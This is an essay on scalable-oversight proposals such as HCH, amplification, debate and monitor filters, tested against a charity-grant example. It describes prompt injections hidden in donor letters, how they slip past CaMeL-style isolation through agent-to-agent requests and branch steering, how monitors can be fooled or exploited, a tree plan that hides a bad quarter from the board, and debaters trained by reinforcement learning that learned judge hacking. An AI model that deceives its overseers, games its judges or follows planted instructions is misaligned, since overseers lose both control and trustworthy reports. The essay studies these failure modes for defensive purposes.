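Even if Hugh had no weaknesses, the tree could introduce its own. Dai compares dividing a task to programming, where each step can be sensible while the program as a whole contains a bug. Programmers make such mistakes constantly. Debugging the tree would also be harder than usual. Someone testing translation software can see at once that a translated sentence is nonsense, but a tree whose nodes can't read the sentence would have to find the error another way.

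Christiano gives an example of a bug that makes the tree dangerous. One Hugh asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. He then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent. But if the charity's board wants to save as many lives as possible, the best plan by that standard could include hiding a bad quarter from the board so that it won't cancel the project. The Hughs who worked on the second question never considered whose values they were given, or that the description might be wrong. Christiano would rather ask what to do given that the description is the tree's best guess about the user's values. This wording reminds the Hughs below that the guess could be mistaken and that the user should be able to correct it. He doubts that good sense would be enough to avoid such mistakes, and he hopes that a better theory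 of what makes a search uncooperative will help people see which questions to avoid.

A critic of Christiano's approach made the same point with the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. If the system orders dinner, the critic wrote, the person inside has no way to express their own taste in food. Likewise, many copies of Hugh could together understand something that no single copy understands, and nothing guarantees that the group will use that understanding as Hugh would wish. Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned. He thinks a system goes wrong because some specific process has optimised it to do so, and that designers can look for that process.

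By then Christiano no longer thought meta-execution alone could amplify security. He had proposed it for that purpose in October 2016, when he already considered it an open question whether the method could work at all. In a later note he wrote that the basic approach was still plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason there, but his other writing suggests several. Meta-execution can only recombine what Hugh can do in pieces, so a tree loses skills such as translation and needs some way to learn from the world. It also needs voting to deal with harmful phrases that turn up by chance, and someone has to identify dangerous ways of dividing a question in advance.

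Research on the idea mostly stopped. Later, a reader reported finding only one passing reference to either term on the forum LessWrong in the previous three years, and asked why. Another replied that the approach sounded like building "a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents", and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

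People who build AI agents have since arrived at a similar design for practical reasons. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models so that the one making decisions never reads text from strangers. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it in trees of agents.

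Suppose the charity's treasurer asks an agent to summarise this week's letters and email the summary to the board. A privileged model, which sees only the treasurer's request, writes a short program that fetches the letters, has them summarised and sends the result to the board. A quarantined model reads the letters and returns the summary, but it can't send email or use any other tool. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the summary in a variable without showing it to the privileged model. If the donor's letter contains hidden instructions, they can change what the variable contains, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, but they can't reach the privileged model. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and can check those records against a policy before any tool runs.

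The variable works much like a pointer in meta-execution. The main difference is that the quarantined model reads the whole letter, so it lacks the protection of seeing only small pieces. CaMeL is designed to limit the consequences if the letter manipulates this model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues split four sets of office and travel tasks among teams of agents and planted hidden instructions in the material. They tested each model on 949 such cases in each set-up. The table shows how often the instructions succeeded.

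| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got through CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent correctly handled a stranger's text as data, but then included it in its request to another agent, which treated the request as a trusted instruction. Every agent followed its own rules and the team still misbehaved, which is a tested example of the bureaucracy objection. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in the next request, any tree of two or more agents with an untrusted source can fail this way, even if each agent is secure on its own.

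Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One contains instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool has returned, and the other contains data that the receiving planner can't see. Christiano's brackets make the same division, with the asker's own words outside them and everything else inside. But Hugh reads his copies' replies to decide what to ask next, which multi-CaMeL forbids. When the copy who considered neighbours and strangers returned a factor of 1.2, Hugh could have asked a follow-up question about it, but under multi-CaMeL he would have had to write that question before seeing that number.

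Committing to a plan so early also lowers success on ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest. Most failures happened because an agent turned out to need an unplanned step halfway through. The low attack success rates were measured on a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, but no model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition resisted every attempt.

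The tracking has gaps as well. Suppose a program sets a variable to "fund the nets" and changes it to "fund the defences" only if the donor's letter contains a certain claim. If it doesn't, the variable keeps its old value and its "trusted" label, although the letter in effect determined that value. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this flaw in CaMeL's software and that their own version inherits it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal treatment of such designs, likewise finds that labels that follow the data are not enough for some plans that can branch.

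Even perfect tracking would leave the attacker some influence. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write out in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on a benchmark of simpler office tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Hidden instructions couldn't add a new action, but a fake button could still fool the model that looks at the screen and send the program down a branch that suited the attacker, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They conclude that isolating the planner protects the sequence of actions but not the information those actions depend on.

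The system most similar to a low-bandwidth overseer is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, and its planner can query a quarantined model about them in a fixed format. If the format allows only yes or no, the untrusted text can influence the planner by at most one bit per question, which may be little enough for a policy to permit an important action. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in its benchmark. Under the same policies, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model.

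One bit is far less than the 27 or so in Christiano's safe limit, but the bits add up across questions. A planner that asks 27 yes-or-no questions about the donor's letter can receive any of about 134 million combinations of answers. A single bit can also change the decision. If Hugh's tree asks whether later lives count for less, and the copy who answers has been swayed by the letter, the grant goes to the bed nets.

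Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, and their standard policies check only tool use. That makes sense for an assistant that sends email and moves money, but the charity's tree only writes a recommendation for the board. A donor who corrupted that recommendation would get what he wanted without triggering a check. The designers could apply the same policy to the final answer, as Costa and colleagues allow, and reject any recommendation that untrusted text had influenced. But the letters, the flood report and the malaria figures all come from outside, so the tree would have to advise the board without using any of them.

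## Rules, monitors and debate inside the tree

A tree that can't use outside text can give the charity's board little information about floods or malaria. One of Udell's remedies for harmful questions is to keep messages between nodes short, but his others let Hugh read letters and reports normally. He suggested giving the exemplar a rulebook and having extra copies check each node's work. He also passed on Saunders's idea of holding a debate about whether a question is safe before any node opens it.

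### Rules for the exemplar

The trainers would give Hugh the rules before recording how he works. The most important rule forbids unconstrained searches, such as a search for the argument Hugh would find most convincing. Other rules would have him decline whole classes of questions. Udell expects a model trained on these records to follow the rules in new cases. He doesn't think designers need to foresee every attack, because a broad rule can exclude many possible questions, though it also excludes some harmless ones.

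One reader doubted that the rule-keeping would carry over. If the stakes are never enormous in training, a model that always keeps the rules behaves identically to one that keeps them unless the stakes are enormous, so the trainers can't tell which one they have. Hugh himself may be of the second kind. The reader imagined asking a tree for the capital of France when Hugh knows that answering "42" would save the world. Hugh would write "42", and so would a faithful copy of him. The catastrophe message from the charity tree could therefore make a node drop its rules by convincing it that the stakes are enormous.

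Rules also have to work at scale. If one node in 10,000 breaks the ban, about 111,000 nodes in the tree of 1.1 billion will run a forbidden search.

Following the rules takes almost no computation, but it makes the tree somewhat less capable. In Udell's example of a credible threat, Hugh was using a theorem prover to check his models of the world. A ban broad enough to prevent that would take away a very useful tool and some of the wide searching that Christiano thinks competitive systems need. A narrower rule might forbid only searches that rank results by how Hugh reacts to them. He could then compare a million flood wall designs by their strength, but not a million arguments by how much they appeal to him. Neither rule would stop Dai's outsider, who does the searching elsewhere and sends in the result.

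### Copies who check other copies

Rules don't help once a node has been corrupted. Udell would have a second copy read each node's notes and cut the node's branch from the tree if something looks wrong, which roughly doubles the computation. But a slanted answer may look suspicious only when compared with the replies it was based on. If monitors reread the whole branch under every node, they will read each bottom node's notes ten times in a ten-level tree, and the total computation will be about eleven times what it would be without monitors. Udell worries about the extra computation because a careful team might lose its lead to one that runs a faster system.

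In 2019 Christiano described a fuller version, which he called a filter. Each branch hands over a transcript of its questions and replies along with its answer, and the filter treats the transcript as untrusted:

1. Other copies look for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript.
2. They decide whether, in the light of that argument, the transcript is a problem.
3. They run the whole check three times and take the majority verdict.
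4. If the verdict is bad, the tree replaces the branch's answer with a symbol meaning "no answer".

The copies who do the checking have their own work filtered in the same way.

Suppose a branch goes wrong at random with probability ε, and a check needs k times as much work and so goes wrong with probability kε. At least two of the three checks then fail with probability about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, that is three in 100 million, about 33 times lower than ε. If k is 1,000, it is three in a million, three times higher than ε. Voting suits this job better than it suits the charity's question, because a check's verdict is yes or no.

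Udell reports Christiano's argument that monitors should keep up as the tree grows, which is roughly that designers build monitors for one purpose while accidental corruption isn't aimed at anything, so monitors should make better use of the same amount of computing power. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one node in a million goes wrong, the large tree has about 1,100 bad nodes. With one monitor per node that misses 1% of bad nodes, about 11 get through. With two independent monitors per node, the expected number falls to 0.11, and with three to 0.0011. A tree a hundred times larger would need only one more independent monitor per node to stay as safe.

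The calculation leaves out two things that probably matter. A larger tree produces rarer and more gripping messages, so its monitors face more cases and harder ones. The monitors are also all Hugh, so they share blind spots that adding monitors doesn't remove.

### When the monitors read the same text

A monitor checking the node that read the donor's letter may have to read the letter too. He has some advantages over that node, because he knows the text is suspect and is looking for manipulation rather than deciding about the grant. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a brief warning made agents almost immune to planted beliefs, though no one had designed those beliefs to defeat a warned reader.

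If the letter fools a warned Hugh 30% of the time, a majority of three monitors fails 21.6% of the time. If it fools him 60% of the time, the majority fails 64.8% of the time. Letting any one monitor block the branch cuts these failure rates to 2.7% and 21.6%, but increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly objects to 1% of honest branches, three monitors with a veto block about 3%, and a node that consults ten copies loses at least one sound reply 26% of the time. The donor could also exploit the veto with a text that makes monitors reject the honest branch on flood defences, which would serve him as well as winning them over.

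Another weakness of the filter is that it starts by searching for the best argument against a transcript, which is uncomfortably close to the searches the rulebook forbids. An argument might win because it exploits Hugh rather than because it is right.

Christiano hopes the checkers will know enough to recognise this, which again depends on whether HCH has ascription universality, or universality for short. For example, an AI might write a story by copying from an obscure book, and its overseer can't search every book. But if the overseer is universal with respect to the writer, it knows whatever the writer knows, including that the story is copied.

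To state this more exactly, let C be the process under examination and A the checker, and let A(X) be the checker's estimate of some quantity X. Let Φ be anything we might learn about the estimates that A and C have made. The checker is universal with respect to C if

E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ]

for every X and Φ, where E is our own expectation. For example, if the checker gives the flood wall a 40% chance of holding and C gives it 90%, our best guess should be 40%. C's estimates include any that someone could reasonably infer from how C works, even if C would never report them. No fixed checker can outdo every possible process, so Christiano lets the checker's resources depend on C and aims for it to need only slightly more computing power than C does.

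In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes universality as a kind of honesty, meaning that what a system openly reports should contain as much information as any other way of reading beliefs into it. He notes that a system is dishonest if it searches for ways to betray its user and doesn't report the search. But if training turns the results of that search into something like a lookup table, the finished model no longer searches and might pass as honest. The whole training process therefore has to be honest. This applies directly to amplification, where each round of distillation replaces a tree's reasoning with a model's learned responses.

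Nobody has shown that HCH is universal. Christiano doesn't expect it to be if its nodes can read any input, so on his view monitors who read freely are not enough. He would restrict Hugh to a small set of inputs, but Hugh would lose skills as a result, which makes it harder to argue that the tree knows everything the process under examination knows.

### Debate as a screen

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method in which two agents take turns making short statements and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who worked on debate with Christiano, compared it with HCH on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a destination. In a debate, two models each propose a destination and then criticise each other's proposals, instead of handing out parts of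 the problem as in HCH.

Debate is attractive because the judge examines only one path through the tree, following the point in dispute, then the point in dispute within that, and so on down. In a tree ten levels deep, this path has ten nodes instead of 1.1 billion. If both debaters play perfectly, the possibility of a challenge at any point should keep them honest in the parts the judge doesn't examine.

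To screen the donor's letter, two models would read it, and one would argue that it was safe to open and the other that it was manipulative. Hugh would decide between them without reading the letter. If the debate had six statements and a verdict, each screening would take seven calls. That is manageable for a few documents from outside, but screening every question inside the tree would multiply the total number of calls by about eight.

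Hugh still has to read what the debaters write, and the model that calls the letter manipulative may need to quote it, possibly including the harmful part. Each debater also gains by convincing Hugh in whatever way works, so the screen partly recreates the danger it is meant to remove, although the opponent can object. Dai's technical appendix would be even harder to screen, because the harmful text appears only after the tree has started work. Neither model could point to a harmful sentence, so they would have to predict what thousands of copies would write.

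### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and question the copy, much as a node in strong HCH can go back to @1. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

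They found no remedy for one trick, the obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that are extremely hard to find. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, and argues:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that each claim is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is wrong, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split each claim in the same way.

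A similar construction works in ordinary logic. Someone defending a claim A that may be false can choose an unrelated claim B with an even chance of being true, and assert that B implies A and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is true, both assertions are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting every assertion this way, a false conclusion rests on 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

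A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long. Whether the argument is honest or misleading, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step they check is correct, while one debater says it probably has no flaw and the other says it probably has one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a good judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for a prime. Their physics examples are more worrying, because they could build misleading arguments like these for every question they were studying. Two honest arguments already had about 30 nodes each with less than half laid out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that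 the flaws are hidden comes mainly from the people who built or debated the arguments.

Amplification has the same problem, as Barnes told a reader. There, an obfuscated argument divides the question into subquestions, some of which the copies can't answer reliably. People can't always tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. Even without dishonesty, Hugh might break "Can we trust this flood model?" into a thousand assumptions, each of which a copy finds very likely, and conclude that the model is sound. The screen is vulnerable too. One debater can argue that each sentence of the donor's letter is harmless, while the other is sure that the letter manipulates its reader but can't say where.

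Debaters often can't avoid this by writing everything out, because a computation that is short for an AI may become far too long to write down once every step is small enough for a person to judge (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, 2024). Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

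### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the final subclaim. The prover gains only if it gets the direction of the error right, and it gains more the further off the estimate is. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

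If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can still reject the conclusion by predicting that exactly one is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can challenge one of these estimates as too low, and will usually be right, but the estimate is off by only ten points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. Obfuscation therefore gains the prover very little.

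The estimator doesn't need to know the truth. The proof constructs the estimator's probabilities through repeated play against the prover, correcting any errors the prover can detect until the prover can hardly tell the estimates from the truth. This works against any prover, so a dishonest one can't gain from an obfuscated argument.

An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it relies on, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. If a conclusion rests on five true subclaims and any three would be enough, ρ is 5/3. If it needs all five, ρ is 5. The protocol rejects arguments whose ρ is too high, even if they are correct. A revision in July 2026 replaced the original definition of stability because three of the paper's authors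 had found an error in the main theorem.

These conditions are demanding. For answers to be right 95% of the time in a tree with four levels and five subclaims per claim, the theorem requires a prover that can answer everything, with a stable argument, on 99.92% of questions if any three subclaims are enough, and on 99.9997% if all five are needed.

The computation is also heavy. With q subclaims per claim, d levels and a question of length n, the upper bound on the cost of one debate grows in proportion to

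q × 2³ᑫ × n × d³ / η²

calls to the prover. Here η is the error the protocol can tolerate, and it has to shrink in proportion to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Each extra level therefore multiplies the bound by about ρ², while it multiplies the number of questions at the bottom by q. Debate can be cheaper than checking the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q. That is so when any three of the five subclaims are enough (2.8 against 5) but not when all five are needed (25 against 5). Even in the better case, leaving out n and the constant factors, the bound for 95% accuracy falls below the number of bottom questions only at about sixty levels. It is a worst-case bound, and real training might need far less. One reader who admired the proof still didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions. That seems right for long moral arguments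 in which every step matters.

### When the judge is wrong

A person gives the final verdict in all these protocols. Some of a judge's mistakes come from carelessness, which screening can reduce. Barnes and Christiano found that ordinary online workers judged badly, and then accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test.

Screening won't remove mistakes that a careful judge makes every time. Suppose Hugh misjudges 1% of bottom-level questions, always the same ones. A four-level tree with five subclaims per claim has 625 bottom-level questions, so if these mistakes fall independently, the tree has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one. The prover chooses the path, so it can lead the debate to one of these questions if it has learned which ones Hugh misjudges. The estimator will lose there if it gives the true answer instead of predicting Hugh's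 verdict. Training therefore rewards both models for predicting Hugh's verdicts, including his mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it defines the correct answer by human judgment. Stability helps only a little, because it covers small chances of error across many subclaims, whereas Hugh makes this mistake every time the question comes up. But an argument that needs only three of its five supports could survive one or two such mistakes, if the supports differ enough that Hugh doesn't get them all wrong.

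A July 2026 research update on models trained by reinforcement learning in debate games reported that the models made more accurate proposals but also learned to exploit their judges ("judge hacking").

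## Whether the repairs work for open-ended moral questions

Experimenters can catch a model exploiting its judge because they already know the right answers to the questions they set. Nobody knows the right answers to the questions about value that led Christiano to propose the tree. The charity's grant raised one of these, about how much extra weight present people deserve. It also raised a harder one, because bed nets and flood defences both affect how many people will ever live. Hugh may therefore need to know whether a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one.

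### A hard case, step by step

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this question famous in 1984. He gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the view that, for any population of very good lives, some larger population of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Few people like this view, but a short argument leads to it. The argument compares three invented populations, using a scale on which 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

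| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million people at 80 | 80 million |
| Mixed | The same people at 81, plus 49 million others at 1 | 130 million |
| Huge | The same 50 million people, all at 3 | 150 million |

The argument makes three claims:

1. Mixed is better than Small, because everyone in Small gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Huge is better than Mixed, because it has more welfare in total, more on average, and no inequality.
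3. If Huge is better than Mixed, and Mixed is better than Small, then Huge is better than Small.

Most people still feel that Small is better than Huge. That feeling and the three claims can't all be right, and each of the four has philosophers who reject it.

Suppose Hugh sends the parts of this problem to his copies. The table shows what the repairs could check at each step.

| Question | A vote | A message of ten words or so | A monitor |
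|---|---|---|---|
| Is 150 million more than 130 million? | Finds the right answer | Holds the whole question | Can redo the sum |
| Does the conclusion follow from the three claims? | Finds the right answer | Works with pointers | Can check the pattern |
| Is Mixed better than Small? | Finds Hugh's usual reaction | Leaves out what the added lives are like | Can catch a lie, but can judge the verdict only by his own reaction |
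| Which of the four should Hugh give up? | Finds Hugh's usual preference | Leaves out most of the considerations | The same |

On the last two questions, a vote can make a mild leaning look like a settled result. If 60% of copies would say that Mixed is better, a majority of 101 copies will say so about 98% of the time. The copies then have a clear majority but no reason to think it is right. Christiano's agent with 99 good answers had the opposite problem, since many replies were acceptable and none had a majority.

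"Is it good to add a life barely worth living?" has ten words, about as many as Saunders's estimate allows for 10⁸ possible inputs. Udell reports that Christiano considers only about six common words safe. The copy who receives the question has to decide what "barely" means. He might picture a quiet life with small pleasures, or years of pain with just enough good days to make up for it, and his answer probably depends on which he pictures. A longer message could settle this by describing the life, but whoever wrote the description would then have much influence over his answer.

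The way Hugh divides the question matters even more. Suppose he is 90% confident in each of the three claims and, independently, 90% confident that Small is better than Huge. A copy who sees only the claims gives the argument a 73% chance of being sound. A copy who sees only the two populations is 90% sure that Small is better. A copy who sees everything has to rule out all four being true, and so gives the argument a 21% chance. If Hugh were 97% confident in each claim, that figure would be 51%. A monitor would find nothing dishonest in any of these copies' work.

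### Arguments that survive inspection

Christiano wanted trees to judge arguments from minds more capable than Hugh's. He worried that some of these arguments would be unreasonably compelling, meaning they would convince Hugh without giving him good reason to be convinced. In the extreme case, such arguments could bring him to almost any position. Rephrasing might defeat a magic phrase, but it doesn't help here because someone eventually has to judge the argument itself.

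He proposes judging it abstractly. Copies of Hugh check the steps without reading the whole, and record conclusions such as "I concluded that [x] follows from [a] and [b]." Another copy reads the record and asks whether those steps should have convinced anyone. If one step was unreasonably compelling, the tree can divide it further. If the record as a whole is misleading, another copy can inspect the record of that inspection, and so on.

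An argument might pass all of these inspections. Christiano calls this a fixed point, and it would limit security amplification, because an attacker who found such an argument could use it no matter how many rounds the system had been through. He found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also thought that surviving so much inspection strongly suggests an argument is "convincing for endorsed reasons", which makes it unclear whether anyone should call it unreasonable. He allowed that a plainly wrong argument might conceivably survive as well.

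The argument for Huge is a fair test. One Hugh writes in his record, "I accepted three claims that seemed clearly true, and I accepted what follows from them." A fresh copy will find nothing wrong with that. Another Hugh writes, "The conclusion was so bad that I trusted my judgment of it over three general claims." A fresh copy will probably approve of that too, since it is often sensible to reject a neat argument for an absurd conclusion. Both records could survive any number of inspections, and they support opposite answers. Christiano may be right that a surviving argument convinces Hugh for reasons he endorses, but Hugh can endorse reasons on both sides, so the board would still not know which population to prefer.

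The inspections also share Hugh's biases. If he misses a fault because he is too fond of neat arguments, he will be too fond of neat records as well, so further inspections add little.

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, gave a more troubling case: a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, then say afterwards that it had helped him see the truth. Carlsmith points out that almost any process can pass a test based on later approval, because people who acquire new values tend to approve of how they got them.

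Christiano could reasonably reply that the inspectors in his scheme haven't read the novel, so they can reject a record that ends "and so I stopped caring about strangers". But a fresh copy who judges changes of heart by his original standards will reject improvements too. A slave owner's copies might have rejected the record of him reading a book that convinced him slavery was wrong.

Part of the difficulty lies in how Christiano explains what a good evaluation is. If Hugh is told that he will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and then believe X, he should believe X now. In chess, "correctly" has a meaning that doesn't depend on Hugh, but for the novel it doesn't seem to. An altruist who learns that the book would convert him to egoism doesn't immediately become an egoist, and whether he should depends on whether the conversion would be a correct evaluation or a corruption.

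Christiano thought the scheme was much more likely to fail earlier, because people might be unable to judge arguments abstractly, without reading them in full. He thought this would be easy to test with human volunteers, and a summer of his own experiments with meta-execution had made him more optimistic. Ought's film-review judges later did better than chance when they saw arguments in pieces, but those arguments were about what a critic thought, which the full review could settle.

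### Intuitions that nobody can divide

Some steps may not divide any further. A person can often answer a question within twenty seconds and be unable to say anything more about why. Christiano calls this a bare appeal to intuition, and worries that a few such intuitions are badly unreliable. His example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange an argument so that everything turns on one of these broken intuitions. He suggests four checks:

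- Put many random variants of the question to copies, changing the details, to find reactions that depend on one particular wording.
- Examine the question abstractly for reasons why intuition might be unreliable there.
- Treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If a thought experiment makes Hugh feel that something is extraordinarily important, that counts for a lot but doesn't settle the matter.
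- Look at his responses to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the whole set.

These repairs are sensible, and they are useful in the population case. If copies hear about populations of 50 million, 50 billion and 50 trillion, all at welfare level 3, and react identically, they are probably not grasping the numbers, and the feeling that Small is better deserves less trust. This is a standard argument in defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, and a tree could test its psychological part with little computation.

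Deciding how much less to trust the feeling would be harder. Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 5% chance that some cause is extraordinarily important, and then has the overwhelming feeling that it is. If he gets this feeling for 90% of the causes that deserve it and 30% of those that don't, his estimate should rise to 13.6%. If he gets it for only 1% of those that don't, his estimate should rise to 83%. To estimate those rates, someone would need a list of causes already sorted by whether they are extraordinarily important.

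Christiano says that if an intuition passes all four checks, it is no longer clear why anyone would call it a vulnerability. That is reasonable, but intuitions that fail are the more common problem. Many will fail the first check because the answer changes with the wording, and the check gives no way to choose between the answers.

Even trained philosophers are inconsistent in this way. In an experiment reported in 2012 by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public judged hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also shifted which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so an accidental influence on someone's judgment about a case can also affect the theory they build on it.

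A 2015 study tested whether reflection helps. Philosophers judged a trolley problem and a version of a well-known puzzle in which a treatment either saves 200 of 600 people or lets 400 of them die, which is the same result in different words. They were as vulnerable to order and wording as other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This is much like Christiano's first check, done by one person in their head, and it didn't reduce the effects. Neither did expertise on the issues involved or having held a stable opinion beforehand.

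A tree has an advantage over these philosophers. In weak HCH every copy is fresh, so one copy can judge Mixed against Small before anyone mentions Huge, and another can hear about Huge first. If their answers differ, Hugh knows that order matters, which the participants couldn't see about themselves. But both copies were equally careful, so he still has to decide which order is better to think in. He could average their answers or trust whichever copy saw more of the argument, but either choice would be a decision of his own.

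A practical tree would consist of models, whose judgments are unsteady. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. In larger follow-up studies, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. People did not show this tendency. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the final training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of these biases.

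The models in that study are old, and newer ones may do better. But the biases probably came from training rather than from the people whose writing the models learned to predict, so a model distilled from Hugh could prefer "no" even if Hugh doesn't. The same bias could affect the monitors' verdicts and the most tightly restricted messages, which are also yes-or-no answers. The remedy is to ask every question along with its opposite. If a copy says no to both "Should we add these people?" and "Should we leave them out?", his answers cancel and show only that he can't help with this question.

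### What makes anyone's reflection authoritative

One natural reply is that Hugh's answers needn't match any outside truth, because what is good for Hugh to pursue just is what he would endorse after ideal reflection, and the tree is a way to carry out that reflection. Carlsmith's 2021 essay examines this view, which he calls idealizing subjectivism and had been inclined to hold. He finds it hard to say which reflection counts as ideal.

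The philosopher David Enoch made the problem clearer in 2005 with the example of a watch. People check a watch's batteries because they want it to show the correct time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Hugh's conclusions determine what is good, there seems to be no reason to make him better informed or calmer, or to use more copies of him.

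Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to find one that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but if facts alone can't tell Hugh how to weigh a feeling about Huge against three general claims, having all of them won't help. The second is to use the procedure Hugh already favours. But he may be torn between procedures too, and someone might currently favour a procedure that locks in their own mistakes. The third is to use the procedure he would favour after ideal reflection, which is circular.

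One of Carlsmith's examples is very close to HCH. He supposes that what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that ten more copies would endorse it after spending a thousand years on each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. In a tree, the corresponding choices are the numbers of subquestions per node, levels and monitors. Meyerson and colleagues could calculate how many votes were enough for the Towers of Hanoi, but here each setting defines a slightly different idea of Hugh's considered judgment. Christiano's equation R[J] = J doesn't remove the choice, since it can have more than one solution.

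Charlie Steiner makes a different argument for a similar conclusion. He gives each node about two weeks, and thinks history suggests that a person can't make much philosophical progress in that time. If the person starts in an unproductive frame of mind, every node will share it and interpret the replies through it. Searching widely for new arguments doesn't help much, because it mostly turns up attractors. Steiner concludes that these problems limit how deep and adventurous such a search can be, and that HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck".

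The population case shows how the luck could work. The argument for Huge fits in a few lines, surprises people and survives retelling. Many people resist it because of a feeling about what makes a world worth having, which is hard to put in a short message. In a deep tree, the argument should therefore spread more easily than the feeling, whether or not the argument is right. Two exemplars who differ only in being 90% or 97% sure of each claim would also reach different conclusions.

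Perhaps the best reply to both worries is Carlsmith's point that the different procedures may often agree. He expects hardly any of his idealized selves to want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they can. People could run trees with several exemplars, several ways of dividing the question and several depths, then act on whatever nearly all the trees agreed on. This would rule out a great deal. It would probably not settle Small against Huge, but it would show the board that the question is open before it spends money assuming otherwise.

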